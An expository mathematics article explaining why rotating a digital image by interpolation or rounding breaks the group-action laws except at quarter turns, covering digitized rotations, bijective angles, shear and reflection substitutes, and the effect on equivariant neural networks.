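# Why rotating a digital image is not a true group action

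## Group actions and how software rotates an image

The rotations of a flat surface about a fixed point form a group. Turning by one angle and then another is the same as turning once by their sum, and an equal turn in the opposite direction undoes any turn. A digital image, however, is a rectangular array of numbers, and a program that rotates it must compute a new number for every place in the array. The result usually looks right, but except at multiples of 90 degrees, it generally breaks the group rules. Two turns of 45 degrees do not produce the same array as one turn of 90 degrees, and turning the image back does not restore it. This matters in machine learning because engineers build image classifiers whose answers should not change when the image is rotated. Researchers try to prove that the answers stay the same, and many of their arguments assume that rotating an image obeys the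 group rules.

### Groups and their actions

A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements. *REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026), a paper on image-recognition networks, lists four requirements for a group. Closure means that the combination gh of any two elements g and h is also in the set. Associativity means that (fg)h = f(gh) for any three elements. The set must also contain an identity e, with eg = ge = g for every g, and each g must have an inverse g⁻¹ in the set, with gg⁻¹ = g⁻¹g = e. Angles form a group under addition if 360 degrees counts as 0. The identity is then 0 degrees, and the inverse of 30 degrees is 330 degrees.

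So far an angle does nothing to anything. A group action supplies the missing part. It assigns to each group element g a map ρ(g) from some collection of objects, such as pictures, to itself. The textbook chapter Geometric Deep Learning's *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* gives the two laws that these maps must satisfy for every object x:

- Identity: ρ(e)x = x.
- Composition: ρ(g)(ρ(h)x) = ρ(gh)x. Applying h and then g has the same effect as applying their product once.

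Together, the two laws guarantee that each map ρ(g) has an exact inverse, ρ(g⁻¹). Setting h = g⁻¹ in the composition law gives ρ(g)ρ(g⁻¹) = ρ(gg⁻¹) = ρ(e), which does nothing by the identity law. The same holds in the other order. So ρ(g) can never send two different pictures to the same picture. The laws also imply that applying ρ(45°) eight times must return the starting picture with every number unchanged, because eight turns of 45 degrees combine to the identity. They do not require the maps to look like rotations. For example, assigning "do nothing" to every angle is a valid action.

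Rotations of the plane pass the test. A turn by θ about the origin, written R(θ), sends the point (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). If R(φ) acts first and R(θ) second, the new first coordinate is

cos θ (x cos φ − y sin φ) − sin θ (x sin φ + y cos φ) = x cos(θ + φ) − y sin(θ + φ),

and the second coordinate works out in the same way, so R(θ)R(φ) = R(θ + φ). R(0) moves nothing.

Rotations form a group action on pictures as long as we treat a picture as a function f that gives a brightness at every point of an endless plane. The rotated picture's brightness at a point x is the original's brightness at the point that the rotation g carries to x, so (L_g f)(x) = f(g⁻¹x). The identity law holds because the identity rotation leaves every point where it is. The composition law holds because (L_g L_h f)(x) = (L_h f)(g⁻¹x) = f(h⁻¹g⁻¹x), and since h⁻¹g⁻¹ is the inverse of gh, this equals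 (L_gh f)(x).

The inverse inside the formula confuses many people at first, but it makes the picture turn in the direction of g. The solutions to MIT's *6.S966* (2024), an exam from a course on symmetry in machine learning, show this with a single bright dot at the upper right corner (1, 1) of a three-by-three grid. If g is a clockwise turn of 90 degrees, the rotated picture at (1, −1) takes its value from g⁻¹(1, −1), which is (1, 1), so the dot moves to the lower right.

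This argument relied on f having a value at every point of an unbounded plane. A stored image is bounded and has values only at pixel centres.

### Pixel-level rotation, step by step

Pixel-level rotation means the whole operation that software performs on a stored image. *Geometric Image Transformations*, a manual page for the widely used open-source image library OpenCV, describes a procedure that follows the backward lookup above. For each output pixel, the program rotates the coordinates back by the rotation angle to find a "donor" position in the source. This gives every output pixel a value. If the program instead moved source pixels forward, some output positions could receive several values and others none.

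The donor position rarely coincides with a pixel centre, so the program has to estimate a value there, which is interpolation. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, rounds the coordinates and copies the pixel at the rounded position. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Let the donor position be (u, v), let i and j be u and v rounded down to whole numbers, and let a = u − i and b = v − j be the leftover fractions. Writing p(i, j) for the stored value of a pixel, the estimate is

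I(u, v) = (1 − a)(1 − b) p(i, j) + a(1 − b) p(i+1, j) + (1 − a)b p(i, j+1) + ab p(i+1, j+1).

The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, and pixels closer to the donor position get more weight. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), which verifies networks that detect runways for landing aircraft, defines rotation this way, as an inverse rotation of coordinates followed by bilinear interpolation. OpenCV also uses bilinear interpolation by default, and offers smoother methods that use 4×4 or 8×8 blocks of pixels.

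Some donor positions fall outside the source frame, so the program must supply a value, called the fill. By default, OpenCV uses a constant value of 0, which is black. It can also repeat the edge pixels or leave the output pixel unchanged, in which case the result depends on what the output array held before the call.

If the output frame is the same size as the original, rotation also crops the picture by moving parts of it outside the frame. The University of Edinburgh's *Rotate*, a teaching reference on image processing, notes that most implementations ignore these pixels. With backward lookup, the program needs no separate cropping step because no donor position lands near the missing parts.

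Finally, the program stores the result. An 8-bit image holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, so OpenCV stores each computed value r as min(max(round(r), 0), 255), which rounds r to the nearest whole number and clips it to that range. A bilinear average always stays within the range, so clipping affects only the smoother methods, which can overshoot it.

In the three-by-three example, suppose the dot at (1, 1) has the value 200 and all other pixels are 0. A clockwise turn of 45 degrees, with bilinear interpolation and black fill, gives the output pixel at (1, 0) a donor position of about (0.707, 0.707). The weight on the bright pixel is 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5, so the output value is 100. Every other output pixel is 0. After a second clockwise turn of 45 degrees, the lower right corner (1, −1) has the value 59, and its two neighbours along the edges, (1, 0) and (0, −1), have 21 each. A single turn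 of 90 degrees would have put the full 200 in that corner and left the rest black.

Which step is to blame? None of them threatens the identity law. At 0 degrees every pixel is its own donor, the fractions a and b are zero, nothing leaves the frame, and the stored value is already a whole number. Turning the coordinates back is harmless at any angle, since R(θ)R(φ) = R(θ + φ) apart from the computer's tiny arithmetic errors. All the other steps threaten the composition law, and with it the ability to undo a turn:

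| Step | What goes wrong away from quarter turns |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | The output can skip some source pixels and repeat others |
| Bilinear lookup | Averaging blurs, and two turns average twice |
| Fill and crop | Invented values replace corners that have left the frame |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Small differences vanish, and two turns round twice |

Rotating an image twice can give a considerably different result from applying the single combined rotation. *EquiVLA* (2026), which concerns models that control robots from camera images, analyses rotations of a square grid of image patches in steps of 45 degrees, with each patch moving to a nearby grid position. For the worst pairs of rotations, the two results disagree at about 31 to 35 percent of positions, and the mismatches cluster near the boundary of the grid.

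### Why quarter turns are exact

A quarter turn, meaning here a rotation by any multiple of 90 degrees, avoids these problems on a square array. With the origin at the middle of the array, the coordinates of the pixel centres are whole numbers if the side has an odd number of pixels, and whole numbers plus a half if it has an even number. A turn by 90 degrees sends (x, y) to (−y, x). This only swaps the coordinates and changes a sign, so every pixel centre lands on a pixel centre inside the same square, and no two land on the same one.

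The steps that cause errors at other angles then have no effect. Each donor position is a pixel centre, so nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation both copy the stored value. No donor lies outside the frame, no pixel leaves it, and the copied values are already valid 8-bit numbers. The rotation therefore only rearranges the pixels, and these permutations combine exactly as the angles do: successive quarter turns take (x, y) to (−y, x), (−x, −y), (y, −x) and back to (x, y). Rotation by quarter turns is thus a true group action on stored images. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, concentrate on these four rotations when they test image networks, because they preserve all the information in an image.

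Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees carry the pixel grid onto itself. A rotation that does this must keep neighbouring pixels one unit apart, and on a square grid, pixels one unit apart lie only along the horizontal or the vertical. *Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* (2026), a paper on dividing images into regions, relies on the same fact. Its method, which treats all directions alike, is exactly consistent under rotation at these angles and only approximately consistent at others.

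Whether a 90-degree turn is exact depends on details of the software. The turn swaps the height and width of an oblong image, so a program that keeps the original frame has to crop and fill. The centre of rotation also matters. The formula in Cohen and colleagues' paper numbers the pixels from 1 to n but places the centre at n/2, half a pixel from the true middle at (n + 1)/2. Taken literally, a 90-degree turn then gives output pixel (i, j) the value of the source pixel at (j, n − i). When i = n, the second index is 0, which does not exist, so one line of the output is filled with black.

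### Invariance, equivariance and networks built for rotation

A function F is invariant under a group action if transforming the input does not change the output, so F(ρ(g)x) = F(x) for every g and x. For example, an image classifier is invariant under rotation if it gives an image of a cat the same label at every orientation. F is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way, meaning that F(ρ(g)x) = ρ′(g)F(x), where ρ′ is an action of the same group on the outputs. A program that outlines the cat should be equivariant, because the outline should rotate with the cat. Invariance is the special case in which ρ′(g) is the identity for every g.

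Both definitions assume that ρ is an action, which matters when rotations are combined. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer before and after a 30-degree rotation of any input. Its answer then also stays the same after two successive 30-degree rotations. If ρ is an action, those two rotations are equivalent to one 60-degree rotation, so the answer stays the same after that too. In pixel-level rotation, two 30-degree rotations and one 60-degree rotation produce different arrays, so the classifier may give different answers for them.

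Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, showed how to build equivariance into a network. An ordinary convolutional network slides small arrays of weights, called filters, over the image and computes a matching score at each position. If the image shifts, the scores shift with it, but if the image turns, the scores generally do not just turn with it. Cohen and Welling's network applies each filter ψ in all four quarter-turn orientations, using the same weights. Its first layer therefore has one score for every combination g of a shift and a quarter turn, [f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y), where y runs over the pixel grid. Transforming the image by u changes the score to Σ f(u⁻¹y) ψ(g⁻¹y). Substituting y = uz gives Σ f(z) ψ(g⁻¹uz), which is the original score at u⁻¹g because g⁻¹u is the inverse of u⁻¹g. The transformation therefore only rearranges the scores. When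 the image turns by 90 degrees, each of the four maps of scores turns and moves to the next orientation. The same argument applies to later layers, and pooling the final scores over all positions and orientations gives an invariant answer. The substitution is valid only if z runs over the same grid as y, so u must carry the grid onto itself, as the MIT solutions explicitly assume. Combining g⁻¹ and u into the inverse of u⁻¹g also requires the composition and inverse rules. An interpolated turn of 45 degrees does not carry the grid onto itself or obey these rules.

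*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025), which studies a related family of networks, derives an upper bound on the loss of equivariance. The interpolation terms in that bound vanish when the transformation maps grid points to grid points. Zaheer and colleagues found a consistent pattern in the first layer of their own network when they compared its output for a rotated image of a handwritten digit with the rotated output for the original. The mean absolute difference was exactly zero for quarter turns and rose to about 0.0013 when they included odd multiples of 45 degrees. They attribute the increase to interpolation of the test image before it entered the network. With a first layer that halves the resolution, tested on tissue images 96 pixels wide, even quarter turns gave an error of about 0.029. A likely reason is that keeping every second pixel of an even-sided grid, counting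 from one corner, leaves a set of points that a 90-degree turn about the centre does not map onto itself.

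## Moving each pixel to the nearest grid point: what has been proved

When software rotates an image, it combines interpolation, fill and rounding, so their separate effects are hard to see. Mathematicians have studied a simpler operation, called a digitized rotation, that moves pixels without mixing their values. It rotates every grid point about the origin and then rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number. The grid contains all points with whole-number coordinates and has no edge, so nothing is cropped or filled. The rounding step sends (x, y) to (⌊x + ½⌋, ⌊y + ½⌋), where ⌊t⌋ is the largest whole number not above t.

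Rounding moves a point by at most √2/2, or about 0.71 of a pixel (Nouvel and Rémila, *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*). But two pixels can land on the same grid point. A 45-degree rotation takes (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707) and (2, 0) to (1.414, 1.414), and both round to (1, 1). Other grid points, such as (2, 0), receive no pixel. The point (1, −1) turns to (1.414, 0) and rounds to (1, 0), while the next point on that diagonal, (2, −2), turns to (2.828, 0) and rounds to (3, 0).

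Nearest-neighbour lookup uses the same operation to map output pixels to source pixels. An empty grid point is then a source pixel that the program never copies, and a doubly occupied grid point is a source pixel that it copies twice.

Pluta, Romon and colleagues (2016) recall in *Bijective rigid motions of the 2D Cartesian grid* that, after rotation and rounding, every grid point receives zero, one or two points, and that only direct neighbours can land on the same one. Two points that round to the same place must lie in the same unit square after the rotation, so they are less than √2 apart. Rotation preserves distances, and the only distance below √2 between two different grid points is 1. Three grid points cannot all be one unit from each other, so no three can round to the same place.

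### The share of empty pixels

Guihéneuf (2015), in *Discretizations of Isometries*, turns the count of empty pixels into an area. A grid point stays empty if no rotated point lies in the unit square around it, which means that the grid point lies outside every unit square centred on a rotated point. These squares have horizontal and vertical sides, but their centres form a tilted grid, so the squares overlap in some places and leave holes in others.

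Write c for cos θ and s for sin θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and take four neighbouring centres: (0, 0), (c, s), (−s, c) and (c − s, c + s). The square around the first reaches up to height ½, and the square around the last starts at height c + s − ½. On the left, the square around (−s, c) ends at ½ − s. On the right, the square around (c, s) begins at c − ½. The hole between them is itself a square, with side c + s − 1. There is one hole for each rotated point, and one rotated point for each unit of area, so the holes take up this share of the plane:

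(cos θ + sin θ − 1)².

This is also the share of empty pixels if the grid points spread evenly over all positions relative to the tilted pattern. They do unless the sine s and the cosine c are both rational (ratios of whole numbers). By Hermann Weyl's criterion, an uneven spread requires whole numbers k and l, not both zero, for which kc − ls and ks + lc are also whole numbers. Solving for c and s then shows that both are rational.

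The formula gives 2.5 percent at 10 degrees, 13.4 percent at 30 degrees and a maximum of 17.2 percent at 45 degrees, after which the share falls symmetrically. For small angles it is close to θ², with θ in radians. A turn of 1 degree leaves 0.03 percent of pixels empty, or about 300 in an image of a million pixels.

Neighbouring squares overlap in rectangles measuring 1 − c by 1 − s, with two such rectangles for each rotated point. Because c² + s² = 1, their total area, 2(1 − c)(1 − s), equals (c + s − 1)², the fraction of pixels left empty. Doubly occupied pixels are therefore exactly as common as empty ones, as they must be, because rotation does not change the number of points per unit area. At 45 degrees, about 65.7 percent of grid points receive exactly one point.

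Which pixels collide depends only on the angle, not on the picture. When Pluta and colleagues marked the colliding pixels on a scan of a human chest for a rotation of about 1.7 degrees, the marks formed repeating patterns.

### Angles at which no pixel is lost

If the sine and cosine are both rational, the grid points occupy only a limited number of positions relative to the holes, and they may miss the holes altogether. Nouvel and Rémila (2004), in *Characterization of Bijective Discretized Rotations*, determined exactly when this happens. For an angle between 0 and 45 degrees, the digitized rotation is one-to-one and onto (no collisions and no empty pixels) if and only if some positive whole number k gives

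sin θ = (2k + 1)/(2k² + 2k + 1) and cos θ = (2k² + 2k)/(2k² + 2k + 1).

The first four values of k give these angles:

| k | sin θ | cos θ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 36.87° |
| 2 | 5/13 | 12/13 | 22.62° |
| 3 | 7/25 | 24/25 | 16.26° |
| 4 | 9/41 | 40/41 | 12.68° |

Each row corresponds to a right triangle with whole-number sides whose longest side is one unit longer than the second longest. The angles continue towards zero. Subtracting them from 90 degrees gives those between 45 and 90 degrees, and quarter turns are exact too. There are infinitely many such angles, but they leave wide gaps, such as the one between 36.87 and 53.13 degrees.

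A rational sine and cosine are not enough to make the rounded rotation one-to-one. *Characterization of bijective discretized rotations by Gaussian integers* (Roussillon and Coeurjolly, 2014), which gives a different proof of the theorem, illustrates the case of the triangle with sides 8, 15 and 17. With cosine 15/17 and sine 8/17, an angle of about 28 degrees, the point (0, 1) goes to (−0.47, 0.88) and (1, 1) goes to (0.41, 1.35), and both round to (0, 1).

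Pluta and colleagues explain the difference between the two cases by comparing two lengths. Every right triangle with whole-number sides and no common factor has sides p² − q², 2pq and h = p² + q², where p > q > 0 are whole numbers, one even and the other odd. Relative to the holes, the grid points can take only h positions, which form a tilted square mesh. The holes have side 2q(p − q)/h, and an upright square can avoid the mesh only if its side is at most (p + q)/h.

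For the 8-15-17 triangle, p = 4 and q = 1. The holes have side 6/17, which exceeds the limit of 5/17, so some grid points must fall in them. The same happens whenever p exceeds q by 3 or more. If p = q + 1, the holes have side 2q/h and the limit is (2q + 1)/h, so each hole fits between the mesh points with a margin of 1/(2h) on every side. The triangles with p = q + 1 are the ones in Nouvel and Rémila's theorem, with k = q.

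This fit can fail for some centres of rotation, because moving the centre adds a shift after the turn. Pluta and colleagues show that the fit holds only if the shift lies within 1/(2h) of a mesh point in each coordinate, which is a tenth of a pixel for the 3-4-5 triangle. At the 3-4-5 angle, a turn about the middle of an even-sided image, where four pixels meet, satisfies this condition because it adds a shift of (0.4, −0.2), which is itself a mesh point.

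These results concern the infinite grid, and a small image may avoid collisions at many more angles. Pluta, Romon and colleagues (2017), in *Bijective Digitized Rigid Motions on Subsets of the Plane*, argue that whether a given set of pixels collides is the more useful question in practice, and offer algorithms to test this. In a three-by-three image, for example, a digitized turn of 45 degrees moves each of the eight outer pixels one place round the ring. No pixels collide, two such turns make an exact quarter turn, and eight restore the image. In a five-by-five image, the same turn makes pixels (1, 0) and (2, 0) collide.

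### An invertible rotation that does not compose

The group laws can fail even at the one-to-one angles, where no two pixels land on the same grid point. The 3-4-5 angle, with cosine 4/5 and sine 3/5, is an example. Before rounding, the rotation sends (x, y) to ((4x − 3y)/5, (3x + 4y)/5). The offset, which is the rotated position minus the grid point it rounds to, can only be (0, 0), (0.2, 0.4), (−0.2, −0.4), (0.4, −0.2) or (−0.4, 0.2).

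With only five offsets, it is easy to check by hand that no two points collide. The right-hand neighbour of a point lands (0.8, 0.6) away from it. For both to round to the same place, the first point's offset would have to be below −0.3 horizontally and below −0.1 vertically, and none of the five meets both conditions. The neighbour above lands (−0.6, 0.8) away, so a collision would need an offset of at least 0.1 horizontally and below −0.3 vertically, and again none of the five qualifies. There are no empty pixels either, because collisions and empty pixels are equally common and the pattern repeats every five pixels.

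Applying the digitized rotation by the opposite angle undoes the turn. Rounding shifts each point by at most about 0.45 pixels, so the opposite rotation brings it to less than half a pixel from where it started, and rounding returns it there.

Now apply the rotation twice to the point (4, 0):

1. The first turn gives (3.2, 2.4), which rounds to (3, 2).
2. The second turn takes (3, 2) to (1.2, 3.4), which rounds to (1, 3).

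The doubled angle has cosine 7/25 and sine 24/25. A single rotation by it takes (4, 0) to (1.12, 3.84), which rounds to (1, 4), so the composition law fails. The first rounding moved the point by (−0.2, −0.4), and the second turn rotated that displacement, lowering the height from 3.84 to 3.4, which rounds to 3 instead of 4.

The doubled angle, about 73.74 degrees, is also one of the one-to-one angles, so this failure does not come from collisions. Both procedures only rearrange the grid, but they do so differently. Checking the 25 possible offsets for the doubled angle shows that the results disagree at exactly 8 of every 25 grid points.

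### What happens after many rotations

Programmers learned to be wary of repeated rotations before there was much theory about them. Nouvel and Rémila retell a story about a simulation of the solar system that predicted the earth would collide with the sun in less than ten years. Its makers traced the error to rounding in a long chain of rotations.

Guihéneuf proved that if a generic sequence of digitized rotations is applied to the full grid, possibly with a different angle each time, the density of occupied grid points tends to zero. When two pixels collide, only one of their values can stay, so this density is also the share of pixel values that remain, and it can never rise. The result holds in any number of dimensions, and also if the sequence includes reflections.

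A generic set here is an intersection of countably many open and dense sets of sequences. Two sequences are close if, at every step, their rotations differ by less than some small amount. A set is dense if every sequence has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and open if, for each sequence in the set, all sufficiently close sequences are also in it. For every positive threshold, Guihéneuf's proof gives an open and dense set of sequences whose density eventually falls below that threshold.

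Exceptions include quarter turns and the 3-4-5 rotation, which keep the density at 1 however many times they are repeated. Arbitrarily small changes to the angles can make the density fall below 1.

The proof follows the gap between two occupied points. In any pattern that keeps a positive density, some gap of limited length must occur often. For example, a 45-degree turn changes a gap of (2, 1) to (0.707, 2.121). Rounding the two end points then produces one of the four surrounding whole-number gaps, depending on where the points lie. One of these, (0, 2), is shorter than the original gap. If the pair ends up with that gap, the next turns can shorten it further to (−1, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, 0), which means the two points have collided.

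For a generic sequence of rotations, some share of the pairs always end up with the shortest possible gap. The squared length of a gap is a whole number, here 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0, so it can shrink only a limited number of times. After that many rotations, the density has fallen by at least a fixed proportion, and the same argument is repeated with what is left.

The theorem does not settle what happens when each angle is drawn independently at random, because a generic set can have probability zero. Guihéneuf leaves this question open, but in his simulations of 50 random sequences of up to 200 rotations each, the average density kept falling and seemed to approach zero, though not exponentially. The theorem also gives no practical estimate of how many rotations an image can withstand.

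### Substitutes that lose no pixels

One way to avoid losses from rounding is to replace it with a rule that never puts two pixels in the same place. Breuils, Coeurjolly and Lachaud (2025) compared several such rules in *2D Bijective rigid rotation*.

The oldest successful method uses shears. A shear slides each row sideways by an amount proportional to its height, or each column up or down by an amount proportional to its horizontal position. Any rotation by an angle θ of less than 180 degrees is a product of three shears. The first slides each row by −tan(θ/2) times its height, the second slides each column by sin θ times its horizontal position, and the third repeats the first. If the program rounds each slide to a whole number of pixels, every row and column moves as a rigid block, so no two pixels land in the same place. Sliding the blocks back in reverse order then undoes the rotation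 exactly.

A rotation by θ can also be made from two reflections across lines that meet at an angle of θ/2. Like digitized rotations, digitized reflections are one-to-one only for certain directions of the line, but combinations of four of them come much closer to covering all angles. With the set that Breuils and colleagues used, the nearest available angle was never more than 0.00015 radians (less than a hundredth of a degree) from the desired angle. A variant reflects pixels across lines made of pixels.

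The ring method divides the grid into rings one pixel wide around the centre. To rotate by θ degrees, it lists the n pixels of each ring in order of angle and moves each one nθ/360 places around the ring, rounded to a whole number.

A slower method is optimal transport, which pairs rotated pixels with grid positions so that the sum of the squared distances is as small as possible. It gives the lowest error but takes several minutes on an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Breuils and colleagues therefore also solve the problem separately within rings a few pixels wide and store the answers in a table.

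To test how well the methods keep shapes apart, they took a 65-by-65 image divided into regions and rotated it by every whole number of degrees from 0 to 90. They counted contacts between pixels from the interiors of different regions, which a true rotation would have kept apart. The table gives the count at each method's worst angle and the time needed to rotate a 201-by-201 image, excluding the time to prepare any precomputed tables.

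| Method | Wrong contacts at worst angle | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport in rings two pixels wide | 2 | 15.9 ms |
| Four digitized reflections | 3 | 3.8 ms |
| Three rounded shears | 4 | 2.7 ms |
| Shifts along rings | 15 | 3.5 ms |
| Reflections in pixel lines | 36 | 43.5 ms |

The methods compare similarly when measured by distance from the true rotation. On images of 201 by 201 pixels, the four-reflection method kept every pixel within about 1.5 pixels of its true position, roughly double the 0.71 of plain rounding, so avoiding collisions reduces accuracy. It generally had the lowest average error of the methods that are practical at that size. The shears were competitive in the worst case and were hardly affected by image size, whereas the errors of the ring shifts grew clearly on larger images. Switching to the nearest one-to-one angle was the worst compromise because those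 angles are so sparse. Breuils and colleagues consider the shears the most promising choice for aligning images.

None of these methods restores the composition law. Two turns of 45 degrees by rounded shears take (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (0, 2), while a quarter turn takes it to (0, 1). In the ring method, a turn of 20 degrees should move the eight pixels around the centre by 8 × 20/360 = 0.44 places, which rounds to zero. Two such turns therefore leave them where they are, but a single turn of 40 degrees moves them one place, because 0.89 rounds to one. With reflections, the total angle does not determine the result. Breuils and colleagues show two pairs of mirrors that produce the same rotation in the plane but different rearrangements of the pixels. Optimal transport calculates its pairing separately for each angle, and nothing in that calculation ensures that applying the 20-degree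 pairing twice gives the 40-degree pairing.

Even if each rounded rotation can be undone, rotating by one angle and then another need not give the same result as rotating once by their sum, because each rotation is rounded separately.

### Why no rule can work for every angle

Could a cleverer rule succeed? For a finite set of pixels the answer is no, and the proof is short.

Suppose a group action on a set of n elements gives every angle θ a map ρ(θ) from the set to itself. Each map has an inverse, so it is a permutation. The set has N = 1 × 2 × … × n permutations. Any permutation moves the elements in cycles of at most n elements. Since N is a multiple of every whole number from 1 to n, applying the permutation N times returns every element to its starting place.

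Now divide the angle by N. Turning N times by θ/N is the same as turning once by θ, so the composition law gives

ρ(θ) = ρ(θ/N) applied N times = the identity.

The angle θ was arbitrary, so every rotation leaves every element of the set fixed. The full group of rotations can therefore act on a finite set only trivially. The proof does not assume that the maps resemble rotations or that they change gradually with the angle.

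The proof does not apply to quarter turns because it divides the angle. A fraction of 90 degrees is generally not a quarter turn, so an action of the four quarter turns need not assign any map to it. The same is true of the multiples of 45 degrees that work on the three-by-three image. That image has nine pixels, so N = 362,880. An action of all angles would have to build its 45-degree turn from 362,880 equal turns, each a permutation of the nine pixels. Repeating any such permutation 362,880 times gives back the original arrangement.

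For pixel positions, this rules out every scheme that rearranges the pixels within a fixed frame. The argument extends to an infinite grid if each pixel must land within some fixed distance of its true rotated position. A pixel at distance r from the centre could then reach only grid points within r plus that fixed distance of the centre. There are finitely many of those, so by the theorem the pixel would never move. But a half turn should move it by 2r, which exceeds any fixed error when r is large enough. No refinement of rounding, shears or reflections can avoid this contradiction while keeping its errors bounded.

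The theorem applies to whole images as well as to positions. An 8-bit greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, each with 256 possibilities, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ such images, a finite number with 1,889 digits. A program that takes any of these images and any angle, returns an image of the same kind and satisfies both group laws must therefore return every image unchanged. This holds however the program interpolates or fills the corners, and even if it treats different images differently. It also holds for colour images, larger frames and values stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, because the number of possible images is still finite.

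Keeping a record of past rotations reduces the error but cannot eliminate it. Nouvel and Rémila propose storing the digitized rotation already applied along with the picture. The next turn starts from that record, so rounding errors in the positions do not accumulate. No position receives more than two pixels, so two layers are enough to keep all the values. However, a finite picture has only finitely many digitized rotations, since the result changes only at angles where some pixel crosses the boundary between two grid squares. For a picture with a radius of m pixels, there are fewer than 8m³ such angles. The record therefore fixes the past angle only approximately, and a turn by β followed by one by α gives a turn by α + β plus a small error. The theorem implies that some such error is unavoidable if the picture and the record together have only finitely many states. The argument does not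 apply to arrays of exact real numbers, because they form an infinite set.

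## Averaging neighbouring pixels: why such a scheme cannot be a group action

*Lie Group Algebra Convolutional Filters* (2023), a paper on networks built from symmetries, points out that some rotations have no well-defined action on functions on a discrete grid, and uses interpolation to estimate one. With bilinear interpolation, the estimate breaks the composition law at every angle where it blends pixels, even if the program stores exact real numbers and never rounds. The proof uses only the fact that none of the averaging weights is negative.

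### Rotation as a matrix of weights

The n pixel values of an image can be written as a column vector p. At a fixed angle θ, the bilinear formula computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of source pixels, with weights that depend on the angle but not on the picture. Rotating the image therefore multiplies p by a matrix W(θ). Each row of W(θ) contains the weights of all the source pixels for one output pixel. At most four entries in a row are nonzero, and they add up to 1 except near the border, where black fill takes up part of the weight.

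Applying one rotation after another multiplies their matrices. The identity law becomes W(0) = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every image unchanged, and the composition law becomes W(α)W(β) = W(α + β).

Take the three-by-three image with one bright corner again, now with the value 1 at (1, 1). For a clockwise turn of 45 degrees, the row for the output pixel (1, 0) has weights of 0.5 on the bright corner, 0.207 on each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.086 on the centre. As before, the first turn leaves 0.5 at (1, 0) and 0 everywhere else.

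In the second turn, the donor position for the target corner (1, −1) is (1.414, 0), which lies between the pixel (1, 0) and a black position outside the frame. The pixel (1, 0) has value 0.5 and weight 0.586, so the corner receives 0.586 × 0.5 = 0.293. Two other target pixels use (1, 0) with a weight of 0.207 and receive 0.104 each.

| Pixel | Two turns of 45° | One quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), the target corner | 0.293 | 1 |
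| (1, 0) | 0.104 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0.104 | 0 |
| The other six | 0 | 0 |

The 8-bit version of this example gave 59 and 21 out of 200, which are the same numbers after rounding. Rounding therefore caused almost none of the damage. Eight turns of 45 degrees should restore the image, but they leave a total brightness of only 0.11, spread over the eight outer pixels.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for proving that classifiers withstand altered images, and it sorts transformations by a weaker requirement. Two applications in a row must equal a single application with some parameter, which need not be the sum of the two original parameters. The paper places rotation with bilinear interpolation outside this class, and the small example shows why. A single clockwise turn moves light from the corner (1, 1) to (1, 0) only if its angle is between 0 and 90 degrees, and to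 (0, −1) only if its angle is between 90 and 180 degrees. Two turns of 45 degrees light both pixels, so no single turn gives the same result.

### How a checkerboard turns grey

When a large checkerboard of single black and white pixels is shifted sideways by half a pixel, averaging makes every new value the mean of one black and one white pixel, so the whole image away from the edges becomes the same grey. A second half-pixel shift leaves it grey, although the two shifts together should have moved the pattern by one pixel and swapped black with white. No later step can recover the original pattern, because the opposite checkerboard turns into the same grey.

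MTF Mapper's *image interpolation fighting fade part 1* (2017), a blog post on measuring image sharpness, shows the same effect on simulated edges. A half-pixel shift reduces contrast to exactly zero at the finest frequency a grid can hold, one cycle every two pixels, while a quarter-pixel shift causes only a dip near that frequency.

Coarser patterns lose much less contrast. If brightness varies as a wave that repeats every L pixels, averaging two neighbours multiplies the wave's height by cos(π/L). This factor is 0 for L = 2, about 0.71 for L = 4 and 0.99 for L = 20. DSPRelated's *Fractional Delay Filtering by Linear Interpolation*, part of an online book on audio, describes the same behaviour for sound, with an error that vanishes as the frequency approaches zero.

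A rotation combines all these cases in one image, because the fractions a and b of the donor position differ from pixel to pixel. On a checkerboard, the bilinear formula multiplies the contrast by |1 − 2a| × |1 − 2b|. The pattern keeps most of its contrast where donor positions fall close to pixel centres and loses all of it where they fall halfway between them. If the fractions spread evenly, as they do at 45 degrees on a large image, each factor averages one half, and the rotated checkerboard keeps a quarter of its contrast on average.

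An MTF Mapper post describes the same patchy fading in lens distortion correction, which also looks up values at arbitrary positions. The post suggests moving any lookup position that lies near the halfway point slightly away from it. This introduces a position error of at most 0.075 of a pixel, but it preserves some contrast and so avoids a large error in brightness.

### Why averaging cannot undo averaging

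In a group action, rotating by −θ must undo rotating by θ, so W(θ)W(−θ) = I. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, note that rotating an image with interpolation and then rotating it back does not return the original. Both rotations average neighbouring pixels, so W(θ) and W(−θ) have only non-negative entries. Two such matrices can be inverses only if, in each of them, every output pixel takes its value from a single input pixel.

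To prove this, let A and B be non-negative matrices with AB = BA = I. Suppose row i of A blends two source pixels j and k, so that A(i, j) and A(i, k) are both positive.

1. For any m other than i, the entry of AB in row i and column m is 0. That entry is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is A(i, j)B(j, m). Every term must be 0, and since A(i, j) is positive, B(j, m) = 0. Row j of B can therefore have a non-zero entry only in column i.
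2. The entry of BA in row j and column k is also 0. Only one term of its sum can be non-zero, which is B(j, i)A(i, k). Since A(i, k) is positive, B(j, i) = 0.
3. Row j of B now consists entirely of zeros. But the entry of BA in row j and column j should be 1, which is a contradiction.

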